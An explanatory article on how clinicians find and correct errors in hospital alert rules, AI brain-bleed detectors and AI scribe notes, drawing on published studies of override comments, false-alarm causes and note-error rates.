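Partners, now called Mass General Brigham, began emailing each day's override comments to the team that maintains its rules, with the cranky ones highlighted. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this programme and a similar one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The two organisations collected 623,270 override comments, covering about 1.3 per cent of their 47 million alerts. The paper gives the collection period as 30 months, but its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41.

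Both organisations also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert, which opened a feedback form. A frown without an explanation was no help, and clinicians left only 2,639 written comments, about one for every 18,000 alerts. Rubins and colleagues found these comments more useful on average than the override comments, because clinicians knew they were giving feedback.

The forms also revealed problems quickly. At one of the two organisations, staff had written an alert to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetic drugs. Somebody who needed a screenshot temporarily set the alert to fire for every adult, and this version went live by accident. Complaints arrived through the forms within minutes of the clinics opening, well before any came through the help desk. The team fixed the rule within four hours,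 by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in one or two encounters a day.

An override comment led to another repair. An alert warned that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, and a clinician replied that the patient had. The rule's list of beta blockers was again missing carvedilol. After the team added it, the alert fired 97 per cent less often. Rubins and colleagues say lists of beta blockers often have this problem, so repairing one rule evidently does not stop people from making the same mistake in another.

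Some comments pointed to a problem with what the alerts displayed rather than with the rule's logic. When one organisation introduced sepsis alerts, clinicians kept objecting that their patients were not septic. The team concluded that the main problem was that the alerts didn't show why they had fired, so it added the relevant risk factors and test results. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians reportedly liked them better.

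The team at Mass General Brigham spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, and up to half an hour more looking into cases. With roughly 440 comments a day, they have about eight seconds to read each one. That may be enough to spot an angry remark, but they could easily miss a subtle one. Rubins and colleagues did not count how many faults the comments revealed, so it's hard to say how useful the reading is.

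Some clinicians also misunderstood the comment box. Some typed their passwords into it, so the team had to build a filter to remove the passwords. Others used it to message colleagues. On an alert about metal implants and MRI scans, for example, clinicians wrote "implant is MRI compatible", but the staff who perform the scans never received these comments.

### Counting overrides instead

The Mayo Clinic, another large American hospital group, looked for malfunctioning alerts using override counts instead of comments. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,500 types of alert that interrupt the user's work. They counted the overrides in the first half of 2023, plotted the trends and showed the results to a panel of more than 30 experts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half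 of all overrides. Overrides were steady for eight of these alerts and rising sharply for three.

The panel decided that four of the eight steady alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulations. Clinicians overrode those four between 86 and 96 per cent of the time, but the alerts' logic may have been sound. One of the rising alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. The panel wasn't familiar with this alert, so the researchers assembled one group to examine how it was built and another to discuss how staff used it. The first group found no error in the logic and no recent change to the rule. The overrides had surged around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19.

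This method finds the alerts that waste the most time, which may matter more to a hospital than a rare misfire. But finding out why people override an alert takes meetings, whereas a comment may give the reason immediately. A faulty rule that rarely fires would also rank low on Mayo's list, even if every clinician who saw its alert complained.

### Empty comments and missing alerts

Comments are useful only if people write something meaningful. At the two Saudi hospitals, physicians had to choose a reason from a menu and then saw a prompt for free text. They entered text for about 0.3 per cent of overrides, and 68 per cent of the entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In the rest, physicians mostly justified the prescription, for example by saying that a consultant had ordered it. Alsaidan and colleagues do not report a category for complaints about faulty rules.

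The hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that physicians ordered for inpatients, so typing a random letter may have been the quickest way to continue working. The comparison suggests that a hospital should read a sample of its clinicians' comments before relying on them. It does not show that American clinicians write better comments, because all of these alerts concerned medication, and the programmes in Boston and Nashville excluded medication alerts.

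The menu of override reasons was not much better, since physicians chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43 per cent of overrides and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for another 38 per cent. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, a report for a US government health agency, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) consider a standard set of reasons. Standard reasons would be easier to compare between hospitals, but the clinicians who complained about the digoxin alert would still have needed a text box to mention a potassium result of 4.3.

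A more basic limitation is that clinicians can't comment on an alert that fails to appear. Brigham and Women's Hospital had a rule that recommended thyroid tests for patients who had been taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Existing patients' records kept the old code, so the alerts declined only gradually. In February 2013 one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert, and it did not appear. Wright and colleagues estimate that the software had failed to display the alert 9,774 times.

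They then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and found that one recommending lead tests for two-year-olds had failed for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions about the child's gender and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left the required values blank, so no child could meet them. An estimated 176,708 alerts were missing, although one child could account for several. In contrast, many users complained immediately when a software upgrade at the same hospital produced too many alerts, including a recommendation that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram.

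Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 faults from 14 American healthcare organisations. In 33 cases an alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Users reported 37 of the faults, reviews of firing rates revealed 17, and override comments revealed five. Only one organisation had supplied its comments, so that last count probably understates how many faults comments can reveal. In one of the missing-alert cases, the connection to an external service that advised on orders for scans failed, and its alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none for four days. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring caught the failure.

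This kind of monitoring relies on changes in the numbers, so it can miss an alert that has never worked for a certain group of patients. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an organisation that turned off its duplicate-drug alerts for drugs given by different routes. This makes sense for a patient who uses ketoconazole shampoo and takes ketoconazole tablets. But it also turned off the warning for patients receiving one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection, a combination that was probably inappropriate.

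A hospital that relies on comments could create more gaps like this. Clinicians complain about unwanted alerts, engineers narrow the rules in response, and nobody complains if a rule becomes too narrow. The digoxin repair may be an example. As a precaution, the hospital could test each revised rule on past patients who should trigger the alert as well as on those who should not.

### Language models as readers

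Language models could reduce the time spent reading the comments. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, gave GPT-4 3,919 comments on eight Vanderbilt alerts and asked it to summarise why clinicians had overridden them. Two physicians summarised the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 averaged 3.4 for completeness and the physicians averaged 2.7. Their scores for clarity, accuracy and usefulness were about the same. Liu and colleagues estimated that a newer version of GPT-4 could process a year of comments on 195 alerts for $8.17.

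One alert recommended preventing blood clots in hospital patients. GPT-4 correctly grouped comments that a patient was "ambulatory" with those about patients walking around. One physician took the word to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic, and the other left the point out. But GPT-4 also produced categories as vague as "specific medical circumstances", while a physician noted a problem an engineer could act on, that the alert had the wrong time for a blood test. The experts judged how good the summaries were, but nobody tested whether the summaries helped anyone find a broken rule. A summary of the most common reasons might well omit the one comment that reveals a fault.

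Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, used GPT-5 to sort comments from a Stanford alert that fired when a predictive score suggested that a patient was getting worse. After discarding uninformative and unclear entries, they had 560 comments on why patients had deteriorated and what staff had done. GPT-5 chose the same category as a human coder for 82 per cent of the comments on causes and 83 per cent of those on staff actions. These figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the coder and GPT-5 had already discussed their disagreements on a fifth of the comments. Agreement was also much lower when the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them into the chat. A hospital that used a language model to look for systematic errors would therefore have to check the model's output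 for them too.

GPT-5 was asked to classify what clinicians had written about patients, not to find faults in the alert. Faults would also be harder to correct in a predictive score than in the digoxin rule, which engineers could repair by changing one condition. For a score, engineers would probably need many comments to identify the kind of patient for whom it was unreliable, and might then have to adjust the threshold or the model itself.

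*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on the overrides themselves, as evidence of what clinicians prefer. This would not need written comments, but it would require a way to tell good overrides from bad ones. A model trained on the Saudi hospitals' raw overrides could learn to withhold the new drug-allergy warnings, even though the pharmacists thought physicians were wrong to dismiss most of those they checked.

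## Radiology: recognising the false alarms of a brain-bleed detector

An AI detector of brain bleeds learns from example scans what a bleed looks like, so unlike the digoxin alert, it has no written rule for engineers to correct. Its errors are still systematic, and radiologists who work with such detectors have learned to recognise many of them.

On a CT scan, which uses X-rays to picture the head in thin slices, fresh blood looks brighter than brain tissue. Calcium, some tumours and the blood inside large veins can look bright too, so the detector has to tell them apart from a bleed. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes how one product, qER, does this. A neural network scores each scan between 0 and 1, and the software reports a bleed if the score passes a set threshold. At Medica, a British company whose radiologists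 read scans remotely for hospitals, a flag then appears beside the scan in the worklist, and an extra image outlines the suspected bleed. The radiologist still reads the whole scan and signs the report.

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic in Singapore that set a chest X-ray tool to a threshold of 0.10 instead of the default 0.15. A lower threshold misses fewer abnormalities but raises more false alarms. Over about ten weeks, the tool labelled 410 of 587 X-rays abnormal. The clinic's doctors noticed that it flagged too many X-rays, and some preferred to wait for a radiologist's report before acting on an abnormal result.

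### Why most alarms are false

Radiologists in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) national teleradiology programme read scans from distant hospitals. They used CINA, a bleed detector made by the French company Avicenna.ai. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) compares the detector's results over 14 months with the radiologists' conclusions. The detector flagged 75.6 per cent of the scans that showed a bleed (its sensitivity) and left 92.1 per cent of the other scans unflagged (its specificity). Only 2.7 per cent of all the scans showed a bleed.

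At those rates, 10,000 scans would divide up like this:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 204 | 769 | 973 |
| Not flagged | 66 | 8,961 | 9,027 |
| Total | 270 | 9,730 | 10,000 |

Only 204 of the detector's 973 flags (21 per cent) are correct. It wrongly flags just 7.9 per cent of the scans without a bleed, but those scans are 36 times as common as scans with one. It would need a specificity of about 97.9 per cent for half its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity. Its overall accuracy of 91.7 per cent is a poor measure of its usefulness, since software that never flagged anything would have been right 97.3 per cent of the time.

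The same detector's flags would be correct far more often in a hospital with more bleeds. If 20 per cent of scans showed one, 10,000 scans would produce 1,512 correct flags and 632 false ones, so 71 per cent of flags would be correct. Other products have shown this pattern in real use. At Medica, where 8.5 per cent of the audited scans showed a bleed, 58 per cent of qER's flags were correct. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) gives 79 per cent for a hospital study by Savage and colleagues, in which about a fifth of the scans were positive. Both of those detectors had a specificity of 94.3 per cent, a little better than CINA's. But with as few bleeds as the VA had, about 70 per cent of qER's flags would still have been wrong. A radiologist who moved from a trauma centre to teleradiology could therefore find that the same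 software's flags were wrong much more often.

The VA's flags were still informative. A flagged scan had a 21 per cent chance of showing a bleed, compared with 0.7 per cent for an unflagged one, making a bleed about 29 times as likely. A radiologist who ignored every flag would be right about four times in five but would lose most of the information the detector provides.

False alarms also seem to slow radiologists down. Radiologists spent an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds on a falsely flagged scan and 8 minutes 38 seconds on an unflagged scan without a bleed. The extra minute adds up to about 77 hours over the 4,464 false alarms. The flags may not have caused all of the delay, because a scan with unusual calcium deposits or signs of old surgery probably takes longer to read anyway.

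### The radiologists' list of causes

The same group later surveyed 65 of the radiologists, including 23 neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). Only 12 (18.5 per cent) agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought that the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. This second view was more common among neuroradiologists (12 of 23) than among the others (10 of 42).

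Two respondents (3.1 per cent) said they trusted the detector when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed with them. Trusting it when it agrees may be reassuring, but it can't correct a mistaken first impression. Twenty-one (32.3 per cent) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the detector, and one commented that it could "frame" them. Part of the worry was that a result might arrive after the radiologist had signed the report.

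Many of the written comments explained what set off the false alarms. The radiologists blamed calcium beside the falx, the tough membrane that separates the two halves of the brain. They also blamed artefacts, features of the image that don't exist in the patient. Some appear next to the skull, some are blurs caused by the patient moving, and others are streaks, which dense bone or metal can produce.

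This list can be checked against several published error analyses. In *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) attribute the VA detector's false alarms to artefacts, calcium, dead tissue from strokes, changes after surgery and some unknown causes, but do not give the share of each. Three analyses of false alarms elsewhere give counts. Pettet and colleagues, some of whom worked for qER's developer, analysed Medica's scans. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* covers a German teleradiology network, and *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* covers emergency scans that trainee radiologists also read.

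| Scans | False alarms | Calcium | Artefacts | Tumours and other masses | Blood vessels | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medica, UK | 69 | 14 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| German network | 88 | 42 | 16 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Emergency scans read by trainees | 101 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 49 |

The German figure for calcium includes some surgical patches and other unusually bright tissue. In the last row, 35 of the 49 other cases were thickening of the falx or the tentorium, a similar membrane near the back of the head. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* reports another 46 false alarms on scans of injured patients. Calcium caused 16 of them and streaks caused nine.

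The radiologists were right about the causes they named. Calcium and artefacts together caused about half of Medica's false alarms and two thirds of the German ones, but only a quarter in the third analysis, or 60 per cent if the thickened membranes count as well. The radiologists didn't mention tumours, which caused between 16 and 22 per cent of the false alarms in all three analyses. Perhaps a flag that points to a tumour doesn't feel like a false alarm, because a radiologist has to describe the tumour in the report anyway. The radiologists also left out old strokes and surgery, which caused false alarms at the VA.

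The radiologists were less accurate about how many bleeds the detector finds. Only 21 of the 65 agreed that it identified most of them, although it had flagged 1,192 of the 1,576 in the earlier evaluation. Some of the others may have answered "neutral", and Del Gaizo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to respond may not be typical. But several respondents complained that the detector mainly found obvious bleeds, and correct flags on those are easier to forget than false flags, which lead to another look at the scan and sometimes a call from a colleague.

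Some of this knowledge was already in writing, because qER's developer warns users that movement, metal implants and the after-effects of surgery can make the tool's output inaccurate. Movement was still the most common cause of false alarms at Medica, so documenting when a tool tends to fail evidently doesn't remove the errors. But the documentation does give a new radiologist a better starting point than colleagues' anecdotes.

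### Questioning a mark or dismissing it

Radiologists who know the usual causes of false alarms can use that knowledge to examine a flag, or to dismiss it without examining it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, saw both responses at a large American teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists in three departments, each with its own AI tool. In all three, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the AI result. The result differed from their opinion in most cases and never came with an explanation.

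The lung specialists investigated these disagreements. If the tool circled a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, adjusted the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised a typical false alarm only after looking, when he decided that two marks were bits of bone that resembled nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of investigation interrogating the AI.

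The breast specialists mostly glanced at the marks and moved on. "I blow so many things off," one said, citing scars and harmless calcium deposits. They read more than 100 patients' images a day and spent less than three minutes on each. In the third department, radiologists estimated children's bone age by comparing a hand X-ray with reference pictures one year apart. The tool reported ages such as 11 years 8 months, which the radiologists had no way to verify, so they looked at the same X-ray again and usually kept their own estimate.

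Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate if the tool can reduce their uncertainty, if they have time, and if they have rich images to examine. A head CT offers much the same options as a lung CT. But teleradiologists work quickly, and those at the VA also knew that most of the flags were false, which is probably why so few of them trusted the detector when it disagreed with them.

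A quick dismissal can still be careful. One breast specialist ignored a mark because the same mass was on images from a couple of years earlier, which is good evidence that it was harmless. Lebovitz and colleagues didn't have the patients' long-term results, so they could not tell which department's habits led to better diagnoses.

What radiologists learn in this way may not reach anyone else. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with staff at a hospital in Brisbane, Australia, before, during and after it introduced an AI tool for chest CT. Afterwards, one consultant said of the artefacts the tool marked, "I can work around it." Another usually ignored the output, and a third complained that the tool had circled faeces in the bowel. Before the tool arrived, a consultant had said they knew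 of no way to report problems with new software.

### When a familiar false alarm is a real bleed

Habitually dismissing a known artefact becomes dangerous if a real bleed can look the same. Blood can spread in a thin layer along the falx or the tentorium, where it forms a bright strip much like calcium or a thickened membrane. Suppose that of 100 flags along the falx, 97 are calcium and three are bleeds. A radiologist who ignored every flag there would be right 97 times and might not find out about the three missed bleeds. The reports would say that there was no bleed, and a teleradiologist is unlikely to hear what happened to a patient in a distant hospital.

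Radiologists can miss real bleeds in the same places where detectors give false alarms. Weissflog and colleagues summarise a study in which an AI tool acted as a second reader for 6,565 head scans. It flagged 28 that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding, and three neuroradiologists confirmed a bleed in 16 of them. The missed bleeds were most often either near the brain's outer surface, just under the skull, or beside the falx. VA radiologists complained of false alarms in the same two places.

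The trainees in the comparison overlooked 12 bleeds, six of which the detector flagged. Two of the 12 were layers of blood, no more than 5 millimetres thick, along the tentorium. Thickening of the tentorium or the falx was the most common cause of the detector's false alarms on those scans. The senior radiologists missed none of the bleeds the detector flagged, so experienced readers can evidently tell real bleeds from false alarms when they look.

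None of this proves that a habit of dismissing flags has caused a missed bleed. The second reader was checking finished reports, so those radiologists had probably overlooked the bleeds without seeing a flag. But the 16 confirmed bleeds show that a flag that contradicts a radiologist can be worth another look. More than half of those flags were right, yet only two of the 65 VA radiologists said they trusted their detector when it disagreed with them. However, the second reader gave far fewer false alarms than the VA's detector, so its flags deserved more trust.

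The published error analyses give the share of false alarms that calcium caused. To judge the risk of ignoring a flag on what looks like calcium, a radiologist would also need the share of such flags that turned out to be bleeds, which the analyses don't include. Until someone counts the correct flags too, a radiologist can treat calcium as a guess and test it, for example against a scan from a year earlier, which will usually show calcium in the same place but won't show a fresh bleed.

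### When radiologists follow a wrong result

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and believe a false result. In one experiment, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In each of the other three, they saw results that they believed came from a new AI program, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. One participant guessed that the experiment was about radiologists' behaviour, so the researchers analysed only the other five.

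Four of the wrong results labelled an X-ray with lung cancer as normal. The radiologists failed to follow up 2.7 per cent of these cancers without AI, but between 20.7 and 33 per cent when they saw the wrong label. The other eight labelled a clear X-ray as abnormal, and the rate of unnecessary follow-ups rose from 51.4 per cent without AI to between 80.5 and 86 per cent. The estimate for the cancers is rough because the study had only five radiologists and four mislabelled cancers. The radiologists also always did the session without AI first, so the order might have affected the results.

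These radiologists seem far more trusting than those at the VA, but they had better reason to be. Half of the X-rays showed cancer, so about 84 per cent of the "abnormal" labels were correct, compared with 21 per cent of the VA's flags. The researchers also told them that each program performed well. Every session seemed to involve a different program, so, unlike the VA radiologists, they had no chance to learn what kind of mistake to expect. The VA radiologists, however, were describing their own behaviour in a survey, and people don't always notice when something has influenced them. Twenty of the 65 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions.

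The study by Savage and colleagues measured what radiologists did in everyday work. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that their specificity was 99.8 per cent without AI and 99.3 per cent with it. For every 1,000 scans without a bleed, they reported a bleed on about two when they worked alone and about seven when they had the detector. The detector would have flagged 57 of those 1,000 scans. If these false flags caused all of the increase, roughly one in 11 misled a radiologist. The radiologists found almost the same share of real bleeds with and without the detector.

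So radiologists in everyday practice rejected most false alarms, but apparently not all. The way software displays its results may also matter. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed 20.7 per cent of the mislabelled cancers when the program drew a box around suspicious areas on the X-rays it called abnormal, and 33 per cent when it didn't. They also accepted slightly fewer false alarms when they believed nobody would save the AI result in the patient's file. The VA radiologists who felt legally exposed may therefore be under some pressure to agree with the detector, even if they say they don't trust it.

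### Comparing AI results with signed reports

Every signed radiology report contains a conclusion to compare with the AI's result. This makes it possible to find errors without asking radiologists to report them, or even to type an override comment as hospital clinicians do. In the VA evaluation, researchers matched a screen capture of the detector's output with the radiologist's report for the same scan and sorted the pairs by whether both, neither, only the detector or only the radiologist had found a bleed.

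The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that makes similar comparisons for many hospitals. It collects the AI's result, the radiologist's report, and details such as the patient's age and the type of scanner. Software extracts the relevant finding from the report, and the registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologist agree. A hospital can then see whether its detector has become less reliable, perhaps after a change of scanner, and how it compares with detectors elsewhere. National incident-reporting schemes, in contrast, usually detect a problem only if someone reports it.

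At the VA, the comparison found 4,464 false alarms and 384 missed bleeds, far more than busy radiologists would have written up. It also includes correct results, which people tend to forget, so a hospital can calculate rates instead of relying on anecdotes. The detector returned an error instead of a result for 3,383 scans, 5.5 per cent of the total. The researchers left these out of the accuracy figures, although to a radiologist an unavailable result is a fault too.

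Comparisons on this scale may reveal patterns that a radiologist who sees a few flags per shift could hardly notice. Weissflog and colleagues describe a study in which a smaller share of a detector's flags was correct for women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The people running a registry would have to interpret such a difference carefully, because the share of correct flags also falls when bleeds are less common in a group, even if the detector works the same way for every group.

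The method's main weakness is that it takes the signed report as the truth, so it would miss both errors that radiologists make in response to the detector. If a radiologist believes a false alarm and reports a bleed, the registry records a success. If a radiologist dismisses a flag on a real bleed, the registry records a false alarm. The detector then looks less reliable than it is, which gives radiologists another reason to dismiss its flags.

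Such cases matter even if they are rare. In the second-reader study, radiologists had overlooked at least 1.6 per cent of bleeds. At that rate, the VA's radiologists would have overlooked about 25 during the evaluation, some of which could be among the 4,464 supposed false alarms. So few bleeds would hardly change the detector's statistics, but each would be left untreated in a patient. The study of injured patients found three incorrect signed reports, one of which had missed a bleed. The AI had been right in all three cases.

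Savage and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. When the AI and the report disagreed, which happened for 447 of 9,954 scans, a neuroradiologist reviewed the scan without seeing either conclusion. They also reviewed a random tenth of the scans on which the two agreed, which could reveal cases where both were wrong. At the VA, the detector and the radiologists disagreed about 350 times a month. At two minutes each, a first look at these cases would take about 12 hours a month.

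The comparison also doesn't show why the detector and the radiologist disagreed, but radiologists can often give the reason. Medica asked its auditors to write down a likely cause whenever they disagreed with qER, and they did so for 64 of the 69 false alarms. A registry could ask radiologists for a similar brief note on a sample of disagreements. It would also have to record when each result arrived, because some VA radiologists complained that the detector's output reached them after they had dictated their report. A comparison based only on the final results would count a correct but late flag as a success.

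## AI-written clinical notes: correcting recurring errors by hand

A doctor who doubts a sentence in an AI-written note may have only memory to check it against, because the conversation is over, whereas a radiologist who doubts a detector's flag can look at the scan again.

Doctors call the programs that write these notes AI scribes. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes an arrangement in which the doctor gets consent from everyone in the room, starts a recording on a phone and stops it at the end of the visit. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, explain that scribes use speech-recognition software to turn the recording into text and a large language model to turn the text into a structured note. Most are also designed to identify who said what. The draft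 usually appears in less than a minute, and the doctor should correct it before signing.

### What the drafts get wrong

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts taken from 11 real consultations. A researcher read the patient's lines and a trainee doctor read the doctor's, and the trainee then checked the draft for errors. Thirty-one of the 44 drafts (70 per cent) contained at least one error, and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. Omissions made up 83 per cent of one product's errors but only 54 per cent of the other's, because the second product more often included irrelevant or misplaced text. A doctor who switched products would therefore have to learn to check for a somewhat different mix of errors.

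In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, reported fewer errors when they rated 356 drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. About a third of the drafts had some fault, and 19 (5.3 per cent) had one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Memory may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The trainees had just read the script aloud, whereas the Davis doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could not report a missing detail if they had forgotten it too.

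The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators checked the resulting notes. The figures are counts of scribes, so a scribe that made one mistake counts as much as one that made several. They could also be too favourable, because the vendors produced the notes offline and could have run each recording more than once.

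| Type of error | California (share of 356 drafts) | Ontario (products out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18% | 17 (mental health details) |
| Invented content | 11.5% | 9 |
| Real remark wrongly included or given to the wrong speaker | 9.3% | Not reported |
| Wrong drug | Not counted separately | 12 |
| Lost negation | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |

Error rates can look much lower when counted per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47 per cent of 12,999 sentences were hallucinated, meaning they had no basis in the original conversation. At that rate, about one in four 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucinated sentence if hallucinations occurred at random.

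A lost negation turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain", and these figures can't show how often that happens. Drafts can also wrongly record that something is absent. One of the Ontario drafts stated that there were "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. A doctor could easily miss this error, because notes contain many such phrases and most are true. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

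The same scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, including eight drug names. Three of the eight name errors involved lercanidipine, and the other five involved pills that combine two drugs. For example, it wrote solifenacin/tamsulosin instead of dutasteride/tamsulosin. A doctor or pharmacist could easily learn this pattern and would then know which lines of the list to check.

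Other errors depend on conditions in the room. The Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five staged visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), raters who didn't know who wrote each note scored the human ones higher in all five cases. According to The Hospitalist, the AI scribes did especially poorly when there was background noise or the clinician wore a mask, both of which a doctor can notice during the visit.

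Doctors who need an interpreter have little chance of learning to spot the interpreter's mistakes, because they can't hear that a translation is wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreting errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. The scribes repeated eight and ten of the ten errors in interpreting patients, but only three and two of the ten in interpreting clinicians. This is probably because the clinician's original English was on the recording, whereas the patient's words reached the note only through the interpreter.

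### How clinicians adapt

Huang and colleagues studied 17 family doctors around Toronto in the autumn of 2024. They watched five see patients, had the other 12 walk through their routine on a screen, and interviewed all 17. Fourteen said their AI scribes left out things that nobody had said aloud. One doctor saw a patient with metastatic cancer. Both of them knew about the cancer but neither mentioned it, so the note covered the patient's weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure but not the cancer.

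The doctors adjusted mainly by saying more. They described their findings aloud during physical examinations, and some summarised the visit at the end for the scribe. When a patient pointed and said "it hurts here", one doctor would reply, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee." Another told patients that the microphone didn't know where "here" was. Doctors also need to record what they looked for and did not find, and one felt awkward reciting a list of absent signs to a patient who had no use for it.

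The doctors would not say some things in front of a patient. One told a woman that she had a lump that needed investigation, then typed afterwards that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Another used the scribe's text box to add that a patient had significant health anxiety. Some left the scribe off when they expected a sensitive conversation, particularly if the patient was new to it. These decisions followed no formal policy.

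Most of the 17 doctors put rapport with patients ahead of a precise note and accepted having to correct more afterwards. Stating findings and reasoning aloud for the scribe may have helped patients, since ten of the doctors thought patients understood more when they heard them. Huang and colleagues did not interview patients about this or measure whether narrated visits produced more accurate notes.

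Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, collected accounts from clinicians' forums on Reddit between 2023 and 2025. Nobody verified who the contributors were or whether the events happened, but the accounts include habits that a doctor might hide from an observer. Some clinicians used the scribe only for the patient's history and wrote the rest themselves. Many shortened its notes. One had to read entire notes to correct "he" and "she", because the scribe often confused male and female patients. Another admitted that careful review of every note "does not always occur", and a third said that productivity-based pay discourages proofreading.

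It would make sense to reread the riskiest parts of a draft first, such as the drug list and the plan, but the Reddit contributors whom Atiku and colleagues quote on checking mostly describe reading everything or not reading carefully. Whether clinicians learn where to look seems to depend on which colleagues they happen to have. One contributor credited informatics experts in the same group with teaching the others how to get better notes. This knowledge can also suddenly become outdated. Another contributor found the scribe unusable after the vendor changed the formatting.

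Opinion pieces offer more argument than evidence. *AI in clinical documentation* (Rai, 2026), an essay by a medical student, opens with a patient whose uncertainty the AI removed from the note. Rai later reveals having invented the patient to show how readily readers accept a plausible account. Rai sensibly advises hospitals to train clinicians in how a tool fails, but gives no data on whether such training works.

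### How well correction works

Biro also led a 2025 simulation of a closely related task, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

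PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of them missed each error. Five caught the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Even so, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent thought them safe to use.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. On average, they missed about 67 per cent of the errors, so in roughly a fifth to a third of cases a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. Those doctors had read the draft closely enough to improve it, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the missed errors. A doctor who is polishing the tone of a reply about vomiting may not check whether the diagnosis is right.

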